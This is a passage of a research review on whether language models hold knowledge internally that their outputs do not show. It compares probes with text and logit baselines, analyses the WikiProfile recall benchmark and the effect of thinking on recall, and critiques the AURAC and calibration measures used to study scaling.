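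How this loss changes with size is unknown. In the 1.7B model, the margin on the maze task reached 0.799 and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%, but the researchers reported no probe score to compare with it.

### When the visible text is enough

In most studies of error detection, the model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues also used this setup, asking the models to write the conclusion of each proof. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

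The results depended on how the answers were graded. Under keyword matching, the text features scored 0.870 on new data and the probe 0.856. When two strong language models graded the answers under a strict standard, the text features scored 0.947 on the 4B model's conclusions and the probe 0.818. Combining the two did not improve the score. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which made many errors easy to spot from the text.

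The keyword grading also created a false signal. It marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, while the language models accepted only 5.5% under the strict standard. A keyword match depends partly on the wording of the text, so any probe that detects that wording can predict the match. Testing on new structures does not reveal this problem because the keyword grading has the same flaw there.

Other research also finds that, in some settings, hidden states predict correctness little or no better than the text does. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states outperformed the best prompt features by 2.4 percentage points, less than the variation between test splits. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval from the answer text alone. One of the paper's probes scored 0.96 on that benchmark but fell to 0.62 when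 the model wrote its own responses. These results strengthen the doubts about Aiersilan's near-perfect scores, which also relied on supplied answers, including those in HaluEval.

But visible text does not account for every result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* predicted correctness on GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, just before the final answer. Features of length and confidence gave an AUROC of 0.731, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.797, so the hidden states hold some extra information. Hidden states alone reached 0.745, which is not much better than the surface features.

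Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report a large advantage for probes on HaluBench, a mixed set of question-answering tasks. In Llama-3.3-70B, two kinds of probe reached about 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the text baseline in their main results. A figure in the paper shows that baseline at about 0.50, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the probes scored higher in both cases.

Response length could explain a probe's performance, and *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested this on answers that were supposed to stick to a given document. Comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little. However, the hidden states came from a separate model reading the finished text. They may contain useful information about the quality of the answer without revealing anything that the model that wrote it represented but did not say.

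These comparisons show that studies in which the model writes freely need a text baseline as a control. Orgad and colleagues compared their probes with output probabilities, but not with a classifier trained on the visible answer. Their probes may well outperform such a classifier, since short factual answers contain fewer clues than half-finished proofs, but their experiments did not test this.

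### Which gaps an offset can explain

A threshold offset can explain a gap only when the output measure depends on a threshold. Shifting every item's score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. An offset that varies between questions can lower an AUROC pooled over many questions, because it changes how answers to different questions rank against each other, but it doesn't change the ranking of answers within a question. A bias toward particular answers, such as familiar names, can distort both the pooled AUROC and the ranking within a question.

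This explanation could most easily apply to the requests studied by Choo and colleagues. Their models had to state three yes/no labels, and a model biased toward yes on one of them would lose accuracy even if its margins ranked the requests well. Measuring those margins would show how much of the gap remains. Orgad and colleagues used AUROC for their output scores, so a constant offset cannot account for the gaps they found.

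The factual results in *Inside-Out* stand further apart. K compares candidate answers to the same question, so neither a constant offset nor one that varies between questions can produce the 40% gap. The study had in effect already included a margin baseline. To compute P(True), the researchers labeled "correct" as A and "incorrect" as B, took the logits of those two letters and ignored all other tokens. The result is

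$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two logits. Since $\sigma$ always increases, P(True) ranks the answers exactly as the logit margin would, and the probe beat it for every model and relation.

The choice of letters may have weakened that baseline. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters could reverse the margin of a model that did well with meaningful answer words. No such reversal occurred in *Inside-Out*, where P(True) was the best of the three external scores, but a milder effect would still lower P(True)'s K and make the gap look larger. Repeating the measurement with the words "correct" and "incorrect" in place of the letters would be an easy way to test this.

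The logic experiments don't show what happens with facts or in larger models, because all the proofs and mazes are artificial and in English, and no model exceeds 8 billion parameters. The probe results are also correlational. Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold after the model had produced its logits, and never altered a hidden state to see whether the answer changed. In Llama-3.3-70B, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a score similar to the logit margin, the probability of "No" minus the probability of "Yes" when the model checks its own answer. This score reached 0.67 on HaluBench, compared with 0.91 for the probes and 0.77 for their text baseline, so some of the probes' advantage may come from wording that a trained classifier can learn to recognize.

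## Stored but unrecalled facts in thirteen models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro

Training a probe requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies do not give outsiders for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues test for stored facts without using hidden states. They give a model a passage from which it probably learned a fact, cut off just before the answer, and then ask about the same fact without the passage. If the model can finish the passage but cannot answer the questions, they conclude that it has stored the fact but cannot recall it.

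Both measurements use only text that the model writes, so the difference between them shows how much the model's answers depend on the prompt, not the gap between its hidden states and its output. Calderon and colleagues suggest that dependence on the prompt may also explain some of the hidden knowledge found by probes, and that a better prompt would get the model to state it.

### Ten questions about each fact

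Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the facts, wrote the questions and used Google Search to check that each question had only one answer. The researchers then checked 237 facts where four strong models had all failed the same question and removed 43 that were faulty.

Each fact links two things in the order in which the source text mentions them. The paper's running example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact of this kind gets ten questions:

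- Two include the source text up to the answer, usually about 100 words. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished last sentence.
- Four have no source text. Two are direct questions, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?", and two are reverse questions, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Each direction has a formal and a casual wording.
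- Four repeat these questions with multiple-choice options.

Every model answered each question eight times with thinking and eight times without. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models have no special training for thinking, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded about 4.5 million answers. GPT-5 regraded 4,160 of them and gave the same grade 98.2% of the time.

The grade $g(q)$ for a question is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. A fact $f$ is encoded or known under these rules:

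$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the pair of questions with source text, and $Q_f$ is the set of four questions without it. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one question in $\mathcal{E}_f$, and knows it only if it passes all four in $Q_f$. The encoding test is always run with thinking turned off, to keep the model from working out an answer it has not stored.

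Combining these results gives five knowledge profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

Suppose a model completes the passage about Oasis with "the Boardwalk" and answers both direct questions, but cannot name the band when asked who played its first gig there. The fact counts as a recall failure because the model passed only two of the four questions. If thinking lets it pass all four, the fact is classified as recall with thinking. A model that cannot complete the passage might still work out the answer by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, which would count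 as inference without encoding. The researchers left out facts that were known without thinking but not encoded, which made up less than 0.5% of cases.

### Whether unrecalled facts increase with scale

Gemma 3 is the study's best test of scale because it comes in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Encoding failures fall from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. The share of facts that are encoded but not recalled grows, peaking at 40% without thinking and 33% with it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases how much a model stores but does not necessarily improve its access to it.

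The next table uses the profile percentages in the paper's appendix to test that conclusion. Each figure without thinking is the sum of the recall failures and the facts that the model recalled only with thinking. The last two columns give the figures as a share of the facts each model encoded.

| Model | Encoded | Unrecalled, % of all facts | With thinking | Unrecalled, % of encoded facts | With thinking |
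|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 13.5 | 13.0 | 94 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 32.5 | 28.9 | 76 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 40.2 | 32.8 | 63 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 40.2 | 31.6 | 53 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 42.7 | 28.1 | 51 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 29.9 | 19.6 | 31 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8% | 39.3 | 19.0 | 47 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 33.7 | 12.2 | 35 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 35.5 | 17.6 | 39 | 19 |
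| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 46.1 | 26.9 | 51 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 31.1 | 18.1 | 32 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 24.0 | 11.4 | 25 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 25.8 | 10.9 | 26 | 11 |

The paper's introduction reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 fail to directly recall 25–33% of facts, while the results section gives 26–34%. The second range is correctly rounded, since the appendix figures are 25.8% and 33.7%.

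With thinking turned off, unrecalled facts rise from 13.5% to 40.2% of all facts as Gemma 3 models get larger, but fall from 94% to 53% of encoded facts. The first percentage equals the second multiplied by the share of all facts that are encoded. From 12B to 27B, the encoded share is multiplied by 1.20 and the unrecalled share of encoded facts by 0.84, so the unrecalled share of all facts stays at 40.2%.

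The share of facts that a model encodes but does not recall cannot exceed the share it encodes, which was only 14.3% for the 1B model. Once a model encodes nearly all the facts, the two measures have to move together. Most of the closed models are in this range. Their developers have not published their sizes, but the cheaper versions are presumably smaller. Both measures are lower for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1-mini, for GPT-5 than for GPT-5-mini, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash and Pro are about level.

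The argument that recall is the bottleneck uses another denominator, the number of errors. With thinking, recall failures account for 13% of errors in Gemma 3 1B, 58% in Gemma 3 27B and 87% in Gemini 3 Pro. Recall failures can make up a larger share of the remaining errors even as recall improves. Gemma's direct recall of the facts it had encoded rose from 6% at 1B to 47% at 27B.

The true improvement is probably larger, because the few facts that the 1B model encodes are likely to be well known, while the 27B model also encodes more obscure ones that are harder to recall. Comparing all four models on only the facts that the 1B model encodes would remove this difference, but the published percentages are not enough to do this.

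### How much of the gap the definitions create

The test for encoding is easier to pass than the test for knowing, so some gap would appear even in a model with no recall problem. A model that does equally well on questions with and without the source text, and passes each of the six with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts and know $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of them. This gap of 33 points is about the same as GPT-5's.

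In reality, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another, which shrinks this artificial gap. The gap would vanish if the six results always agreed. GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions on 74%. It passed all four on 64.6%, slightly more than the 61.3% expected if success in the two directions were independent. It therefore mostly failed the direct and reverse questions on different facts. If knowing a fact meant passing only the direct questions, the unrecalled share of its encoded facts would be 17% instead of 35%.

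Whether to count reverse questions depends on what "knowing" should mean. Someone who knows that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk may still be unable to answer when asked which famous band started there, and few people would say that person doesn't know the fact. But the 17% is closer to what most people would mean by failing to recall a stored fact.

The paper's robustness checks do not address this problem. Raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99 left encoding nearly complete in the strongest models, but a model still had to pass only one of two questions for a fact to count as encoded, and all four questions for it to count as known. Calderon and colleagues also found no significant difference between the formal and casual wordings in 104 statistical tests. These tests compare overall success rates, and two wordings can have the same success rate while failing on different facts.

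Another problem is that the source text may help a model guess. In one WikiProfile item, the passage names three members of the Scottish band Love and Money and stops just before the bassist's name. Two of the other questions ask for the bassist without all this detail. The researchers told Gemini-2.5-Pro to reject answers that the passage made easy to guess, but they did not measure how often guessing still worked. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a stricter design, which compares giving a model only the first token of the correct answer with giving it the first token of a wrong answer. The wrong answers are of the same type and equally probable beforehand, so the comparison can show whether the correct token reminds the model of the answer or just narrows the options.

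The choice of pass rule also has a large effect in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on questions with several documented answers. The three strongest models gave no verified answer for only 2.2% to 2.7% of the questions. When passing required every documented answer, the best open-weight model with more than a trillion parameters passed on 52%.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. The other frontier models show the same pattern. In the three smallest Gemma models, the difference in recall is not substantially larger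 than the difference in encoding, so storage matters much more in those models.

The researchers infer that rare facts are usually stored but hard to recall. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a blog post about the paper, defends this inference. It accepts that using a loose test and a strict one makes some gap inevitable, but argues that if the strictness of the tests were responsible, the differences in encoding and in recall would change together.

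A general weakness on rare facts could produce this pattern without any special difficulty in recalling them. Nearly all facts pass the easy test, so it shows little difference between popular and rare facts, while the hard test magnifies the difference. If a model's answers were independent, it would match Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rates with a probability of about 0.93 of passing each question on popular facts and 0.77 on rare ones. It would then know about 75% of the popular facts and 34% of the rare ones, a difference of about 40 points. The real difference is only about half as large.

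The data still show that most rare facts in WikiProfile left some trace in the strongest models, because these models could usually supply the answer in its original context. They do not show that the models store rare facts as strongly as popular ones. A fact that Gemini 3 Pro can produce only with 100 words of help may be weakly stored, a possibility that the metaphor of a full or empty shelf leaves out.

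*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models how well language models recall scholarly references as a function of parameter count and how often a topic appears in training data. Recall quality follows an S-shaped curve, from invented references to almost entirely correct ones. Larger models mainly extend recall to rarer topics that smaller models could not handle, rather than improving evenly on all topics. The paper does not try to separate storage from access.

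### Recognizing an answer to a reversed question

Berglund and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer when given B and asked for A. They named this the reversal curse, and researchers have often taken it to mean that a model stores a fact in only one direction. In WikiProfile, all of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also recalled fewer facts when answering reverse questions.

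In the multiple-choice version, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but cannot always produce the answer when asked in reverse.

However, a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without a two-way association. If it is asked which band first played at the Boardwalk and "Oasis" is one of the four options, it can recall where Oasis first played, check whether that was the Boardwalk, and do the same for the other three. A model that stored the fact only in the direction from Oasis to the Boardwalk would therefore also fail when it has to produce the name "Oasis" and succeed when the name is among the options.

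The options can also contain clues to the answer. One reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the four choices, so anyone can rule it out without knowing the fact. Scoring the models on the options alone, as Chandak and colleagues did for other benchmarks, would show how often such clues help.

Still, the result shows that a model can store something about a fact it cannot produce in reverse. In many cases, though, models that fail to recall a fact also fail to recognize it. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could recognize a fact they could not recall 37.8% of the time, but it did not first check whether the models had encoded the facts.

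### What thinking recovers

The models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of their encoded but unrecalled facts by thinking, but a much smaller share of the facts they had not encoded. The paper gives this smaller share as 5% to 20% in one place and 5% to 15% in another, while the percentages in its appendix imply 4% to 19%. Some of these percentages are based on very few facts. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts.

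The recovered shares are somewhat inflated because they count facts that became known with thinking but don't subtract those that became unknown. Some facts must also lie close to the pass mark, and a few of these would have passed on a second set of eight answers without thinking. But chance is unlikely to explain the fall in GPT-5's unrecalled share from 33.7% to 12.2% of all facts.

Thinking adds the most percentage points where direct recall is weakest. In GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the difference between them from 9 points to 2. In Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, reducing the difference from 21.4 points to 12.5. However, the ratio of the two failure rates grew. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.4 times as likely to fail on an encoded rare fact as on an encoded popular one without thinking (36.7% against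 15.4%), and about four times as likely with thinking (16.6% against 4.1%).

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps, since recalling where Oasis first played takes no chain of logic.

When the models trained to think did so, they became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of their attempts at the same question. This suggests that they didn't improve just by varying their answers more, which would make one of the eight more likely to be right by chance but would reduce consistency. Step-by-step prompting reduced consistency in the Gemma models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, so variety may explain much of their improvement.

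A model might also infer the answer from other facts, as in the Manchester example. This is harder to rule out, because a model that has not stored where Oasis first played may also lack the facts needed to infer it. The researchers prefer the third explanation, that thinking helps a model recall a fact it has stored. This explanation fits the large difference between encoded and unencoded facts, and the questions need no reasoning, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out inference.

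### Extra computation and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, filler text recovered part of the benefit of thinking, but models might perform better whenever they are in thinking mode, whatever happens in it. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues also included the filler sentence only once. Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse with the single sentence than with the sentence repeated to the length of its original thinking, so the extra computation itself must help.

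On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, results improved with up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined. No amount of filler produced results as good as those from real thinking.

The rest of the benefit comes largely from what the model writes while thinking. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave it the list without the line that revealed the answer, and it still answered correctly. It was wrong when they replaced the list with filler of the same length.

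Recalling related facts is risky because the model can get them wrong too. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking per question. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71.1% of the time when all the recalled facts were true and 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among samples for the same question, those with false facts were still less often correct, but the difference was much smaller. Keeping only samples whose facts were all correct would have raised expected accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions and from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified.

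The study's claim that less capable models have more hidden knowledge depends heavily on the denominator, as the Gemma 3 results show. The benefit of thinking falls from 35% in the 4B model to 24% in the 27B model when measured against the number of facts each model recalls directly, but it rises from 11% to 21% as a share of the facts each model had encoded but could not recall directly.

Reasoning models may also miss some facts they could recall when they think in their default way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concludes that such models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can teach them to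 do better.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also improve direct recall. The training makes a model's rare correct answers more likely without teaching it new facts. It works only if the model occasionally produces the right answer, so it could not easily help with the questions in *Inside-Out* where a probe ranked the correct answer first but the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

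### Other facts and later models

Calderon and colleagues caution that the almost complete encoding found on WikiProfile may not hold beyond Wikipedia. WikiProfile's facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and developers are likely to favor Wikipedia as training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests models on factual questions in tiers of increasing difficulty and finds much more room for improvement. Frontier models answer only about 22% to 28% of the hardest tier correctly. Across models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, overall accuracy rises by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in size.

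Thinking added only about 2 points in that study and had no effect on the hardest tier. The benchmark doesn't separately test whether a model has stored a fact, so the models may have stored some of the hardest facts but failed to recall them even with thinking. The simpler explanation is that they never stored most of these facts, in which case larger models would still have many left to learn.

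The newest models with published WikiProfile results are GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models. The researchers' August 2026 summary reports the same 13 models. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure in the table, so a newer version does not always recall facts better.

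## Whether stronger truth signals in larger models show a wider gap

Calderon and colleagues compared what models of different sizes write, but did not examine hidden states. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a hidden-state detector on models of three sizes, without measuring how much the output alone reveals at each size. They suggest that the gap between internal representations and output "may widen with model scale", and take their results as support.

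### What DRIFT measured

The detector is a small neural network that reads the hidden states from one middle layer and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained it on answers that GPT-4o had graded. They suppose that a model's last layers discard information about confidence because predicting the next token does not require it. If larger models discard more of this information, a detector that reads the middle layers should work better on them.

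They tested this on the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, using WebQuestions, which has short questions about people, places and things, and MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions. As the models grew, the detector's AUROC stayed about the same on WebQuestions and rose on MMLU-Pro. A second measure, the area under the rejection–accuracy curve (AURAC), rose on both. On MMLU-Pro, AURAC was 12.7 points higher for the 32B model than for the 7B model.

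These results describe only internal knowledge. If the output's informativeness improves as much as the detector does, the gap stays the same. The gap can also shrink, as the probe's advantage over the logit margin did in the logic task of Villuri and colleagues.

Bhatnagar and colleagues report an external score for the 7B model, semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread across groups that share a meaning. Its AUROC was 0.741 on MMLU-Pro and 0.807 on WebQuestions. The detector's was 0.871 and 0.877, so the gaps were 0.130 and 0.070. The paper gives no external score for the 14B and 32B models, so the gaps can't be compared across sizes to test the hypothesis.

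### How AURAC rises without a better detector

To draw a rejection–accuracy curve, researchers rank a model's answers by the detector's confidence, keep the most confident share $c$, and record the accuracy of the answers they kept. AURAC is the average height of the curve:

$$\text{AURAC} = \int_0^1 \text{Acc}(c)\, dc$$

Suppose a detector ranks five answers from most to least confident, and in that order they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The accuracy is 100% for the top one and the top two, then 67%, 75% and 60% as the rest are added. These five accuracies average about 80%.

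A useless detector ranks the answers at random. The expected accuracy of the answers we keep then equals the model's overall accuracy $a$, whatever share $c$ we keep, so AURAC is $a$. A perfect detector ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Accuracy stays at 100% until we have kept all the right answers, at $c = a$, and then falls as $a/c$, which gives an AURAC of $a(1 - \ln a)$.

| Model's accuracy | Useless detector: AUROC | AURAC | Perfect detector: AUROC | AURAC |
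|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.91 |

If a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a useless detector gains 20 points of AURAC while its AUROC stays at chance. AURAC is a sensible measure of how reliable the accepted answers will be, but a higher AURAC alone does not show that a larger model's hidden states carry a clearer signal.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Higher accuracy alone would raise AURAC by 12.7 points if accuracy reached 49.3% with a useless detector, or about 52% with a perfect one. A gain of 13 to 15 points in accuracy would not be unusual for a model more than four times as large. The Qwen3 models that Park and colleagues tested gained 23 points on TruthfulQA between 4B and 32B. Bhatnagar and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the two larger models, so higher accuracy could account for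 the whole increase in AURAC. On WebQuestions, AURAC rose while AUROC stayed flat, as we would expect if the models improved and the detector did not.

The accuracies behind the curves are also uncertain. The paper's example rejection–accuracy curve shows Qwen2.5-7B with 85.7% accuracy on TriviaQA before any answers are rejected, but the paper's table of grades lists 56.7% for the same model.

The higher AUROC on MMLU-Pro is better evidence, because AUROC does not rise automatically with accuracy. It suggests that the detector separates right from wrong answers more cleanly in the larger models. Part of the improvement may come from larger models usually having longer hidden states, which give the detector more input features.

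### Whether larger models reason less faithfully

The hypothesis in *DRIFT* also rests on the claim that larger models' written reasoning can be less faithful, meaning that it less closely matches the process that produced the answer. For this claim, Bhatnagar and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). As its title indicates, that paper is about models trained to reason, and such training is a different variable from size. *DRIFT* doesn't mention any comparison of model sizes from that paper.

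In an earlier study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared models of different sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tasks. They measured how often a model's answer changed when it reasoned first, and treated frequent changes as a sign that the model relied on its reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model. On addition problems, reliance fell steadily with size and was lower for easier problems.

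Lanham and colleagues had predicted this, because larger models can answer more questions without reasoning. But if a model gives the right answer directly, that answer is not hidden. High accuracy also limits how often the answers with and without reasoning can differ. On the easiest set of science questions, the 175B model was right 96% of the time in both conditions, so its two sets of answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions.

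*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that smaller models' answers often stayed the same because the models favored a particular letter. After correcting for this, the small models no longer looked unfaithful, and the paper argues that the measure may largely track accuracy. Later findings are mixed, though *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that finds larger models generally more faithful. All of these studies compare outputs with other outputs, so they don't measure what the hidden states contain.

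### Truth signals across negation

Other evidence suggests that truth becomes easier to read from the hidden states of more capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. A probe that detects truth should classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as true, while one that relies on surface features may classify it as false.

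The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the models rather than the probes.

This is a loose test, because any AUROC above 0.5 counts as success. The models also differ in more than size. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger Llama-2-13B, and the two versions of the 70B model got different results. Within each generation, the larger model still did better, succeeding on four topics against none in Llama 2 and on five or six against four in Llama 3.1.

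The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the negation test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on layers 4 to 10 ranked the negated statements almost entirely backwards, but probes on the middle layers ranked them well. Bao and colleagues probed this model at layer 12, which falls in the transition between the two. They also probed Llama-2-7B at layer 12, so a probe on a later layer might have succeeded there, but Poulis and colleagues did not test Llama 2.

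They also found that the signal is weak for some types of truth. Probes worked almost perfectly on single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, but did worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Performance began to drop with lists of three cities. A probe trained and tested on lists of five reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two, where no real counting is needed, reached only 0.57 on lists of five. Probes also did worse on arithmetic with two or three operations.

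This pattern held in all four models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not generalize noticeably better to the harder factual tasks. So a clearer signal for simple facts does not necessarily mean a clearer signal for everything the model can compute. Neither Poulis and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own answers, so their studies do not show how the gap changes with model size.

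### A gap that widens against a weak baseline

*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal and an external score for models of different sizes. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of fixed vectors, which it adds to the hidden state in varying amounts. The internal score comes from TruthV, a method that uses 30 labeled questions to find the vectors whose amounts are most often highest for the correct option. TruthV then answers new questions by a vote of the best 0.1% of vectors. The external score is the probability the model gives to the text of each option, and the most probable option counts as its answer.

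The table gives the average accuracy on ten multiple-choice datasets and the gap in percentage points, calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | TruthV | Most probable text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70.3% | 49.3% | 21.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 52.1% | 26.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.0% | 41.7% | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 70.2% | 44.2% | 26.1 |

Here the gap widens with size in both families. The relative gap grows too, from 43% to 51% in Gemma 2 and from 58% to 59% in Llama 2. The internal method uses few labels, so it is less likely to have learned the task from its examples, which is a common objection to probes.

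The external score is weak, however. On CosmosQA, which has four options per question, it picked out the correct answer 23% to 30% of the time in these four models, close to the 25% from guessing. The probability of a text depends on its length and wording as well as its truth, and the model does not see the options side by side. A larger model may therefore be much better at choosing among options it can see without scoring much higher on this measure.

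How a study measures a model's output can plausibly determine whether it finds a widening or a narrowing gap. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2's gap grew from 22.4 to 35.9 points, partly because the external score fell from 47.0% to 43.8%. Common misconceptions appear often in text, so a model that predicts text better may also assign them higher probability. When Park and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models the options and had them choose a letter, the gap on TruthfulQA shrank by more than half between 4B and 32B. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models and the sets of options differ.

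The weak baseline may not explain all of the widening. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, the external score was right 75% to 78% of the time, yet the gap still grew from 3.3 to 9.7 points in Gemma 2 and from 2.0 to 3.8 in Llama 2. But on TruthfulQA, the gap in Llama 2 fell from 35.3 to 31.7 points.

### Larger models also judge their own answers better

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early study of how self-assessment changes with model size. It covers models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with visible options, larger models were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often the answers were right. The paper also reports that TruthfulQA results did not get worse with size in this format, which supports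 the point about visible options.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions. They showed a model one of its answers and computed P(True), the probability it assigned to the answer being true. In almost all cases, this self-evaluation improved with size. The difference in accuracy between answers with P(True) above 0.5 and all answers also grew with size, so the output probabilities became more useful for picking out right answers. Good calibration usually required examples in the prompt.

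*DRIFT* cites the paper by Kadavath and colleagues as earlier evidence that detectors work better on larger models. They trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether a model could answer it, and its AUROC on new kinds of questions generally rose with model size. But P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct, also improved with size. The paper does not compare the two directly, because the classifier predicts whether the model can answer a question, not whether one particular answer is correct.

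Stated confidence, where a model writes something like "90% sure", has improved less clearly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compares models from Qwen3-4B to GPT OSS 120B and finds that stated confidence generally gets better at separating right from wrong answers as models get larger, though it starts low. The paper also computes its own score from the balance of hedging and checking in a model's written reasoning. The AUROC of this score rose from 0.775 for Qwen3-4B to 0.841 for GPT OSS 120B. The score counts as external knowledge because it uses only visible text.

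Calibration can overstate progress for much the same reason as AURAC. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose toward that level. A model that always states 90% confidence is off by 50 points when it is right 40% of the time and by only 10 when it is right 80% of the time, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers in both cases.

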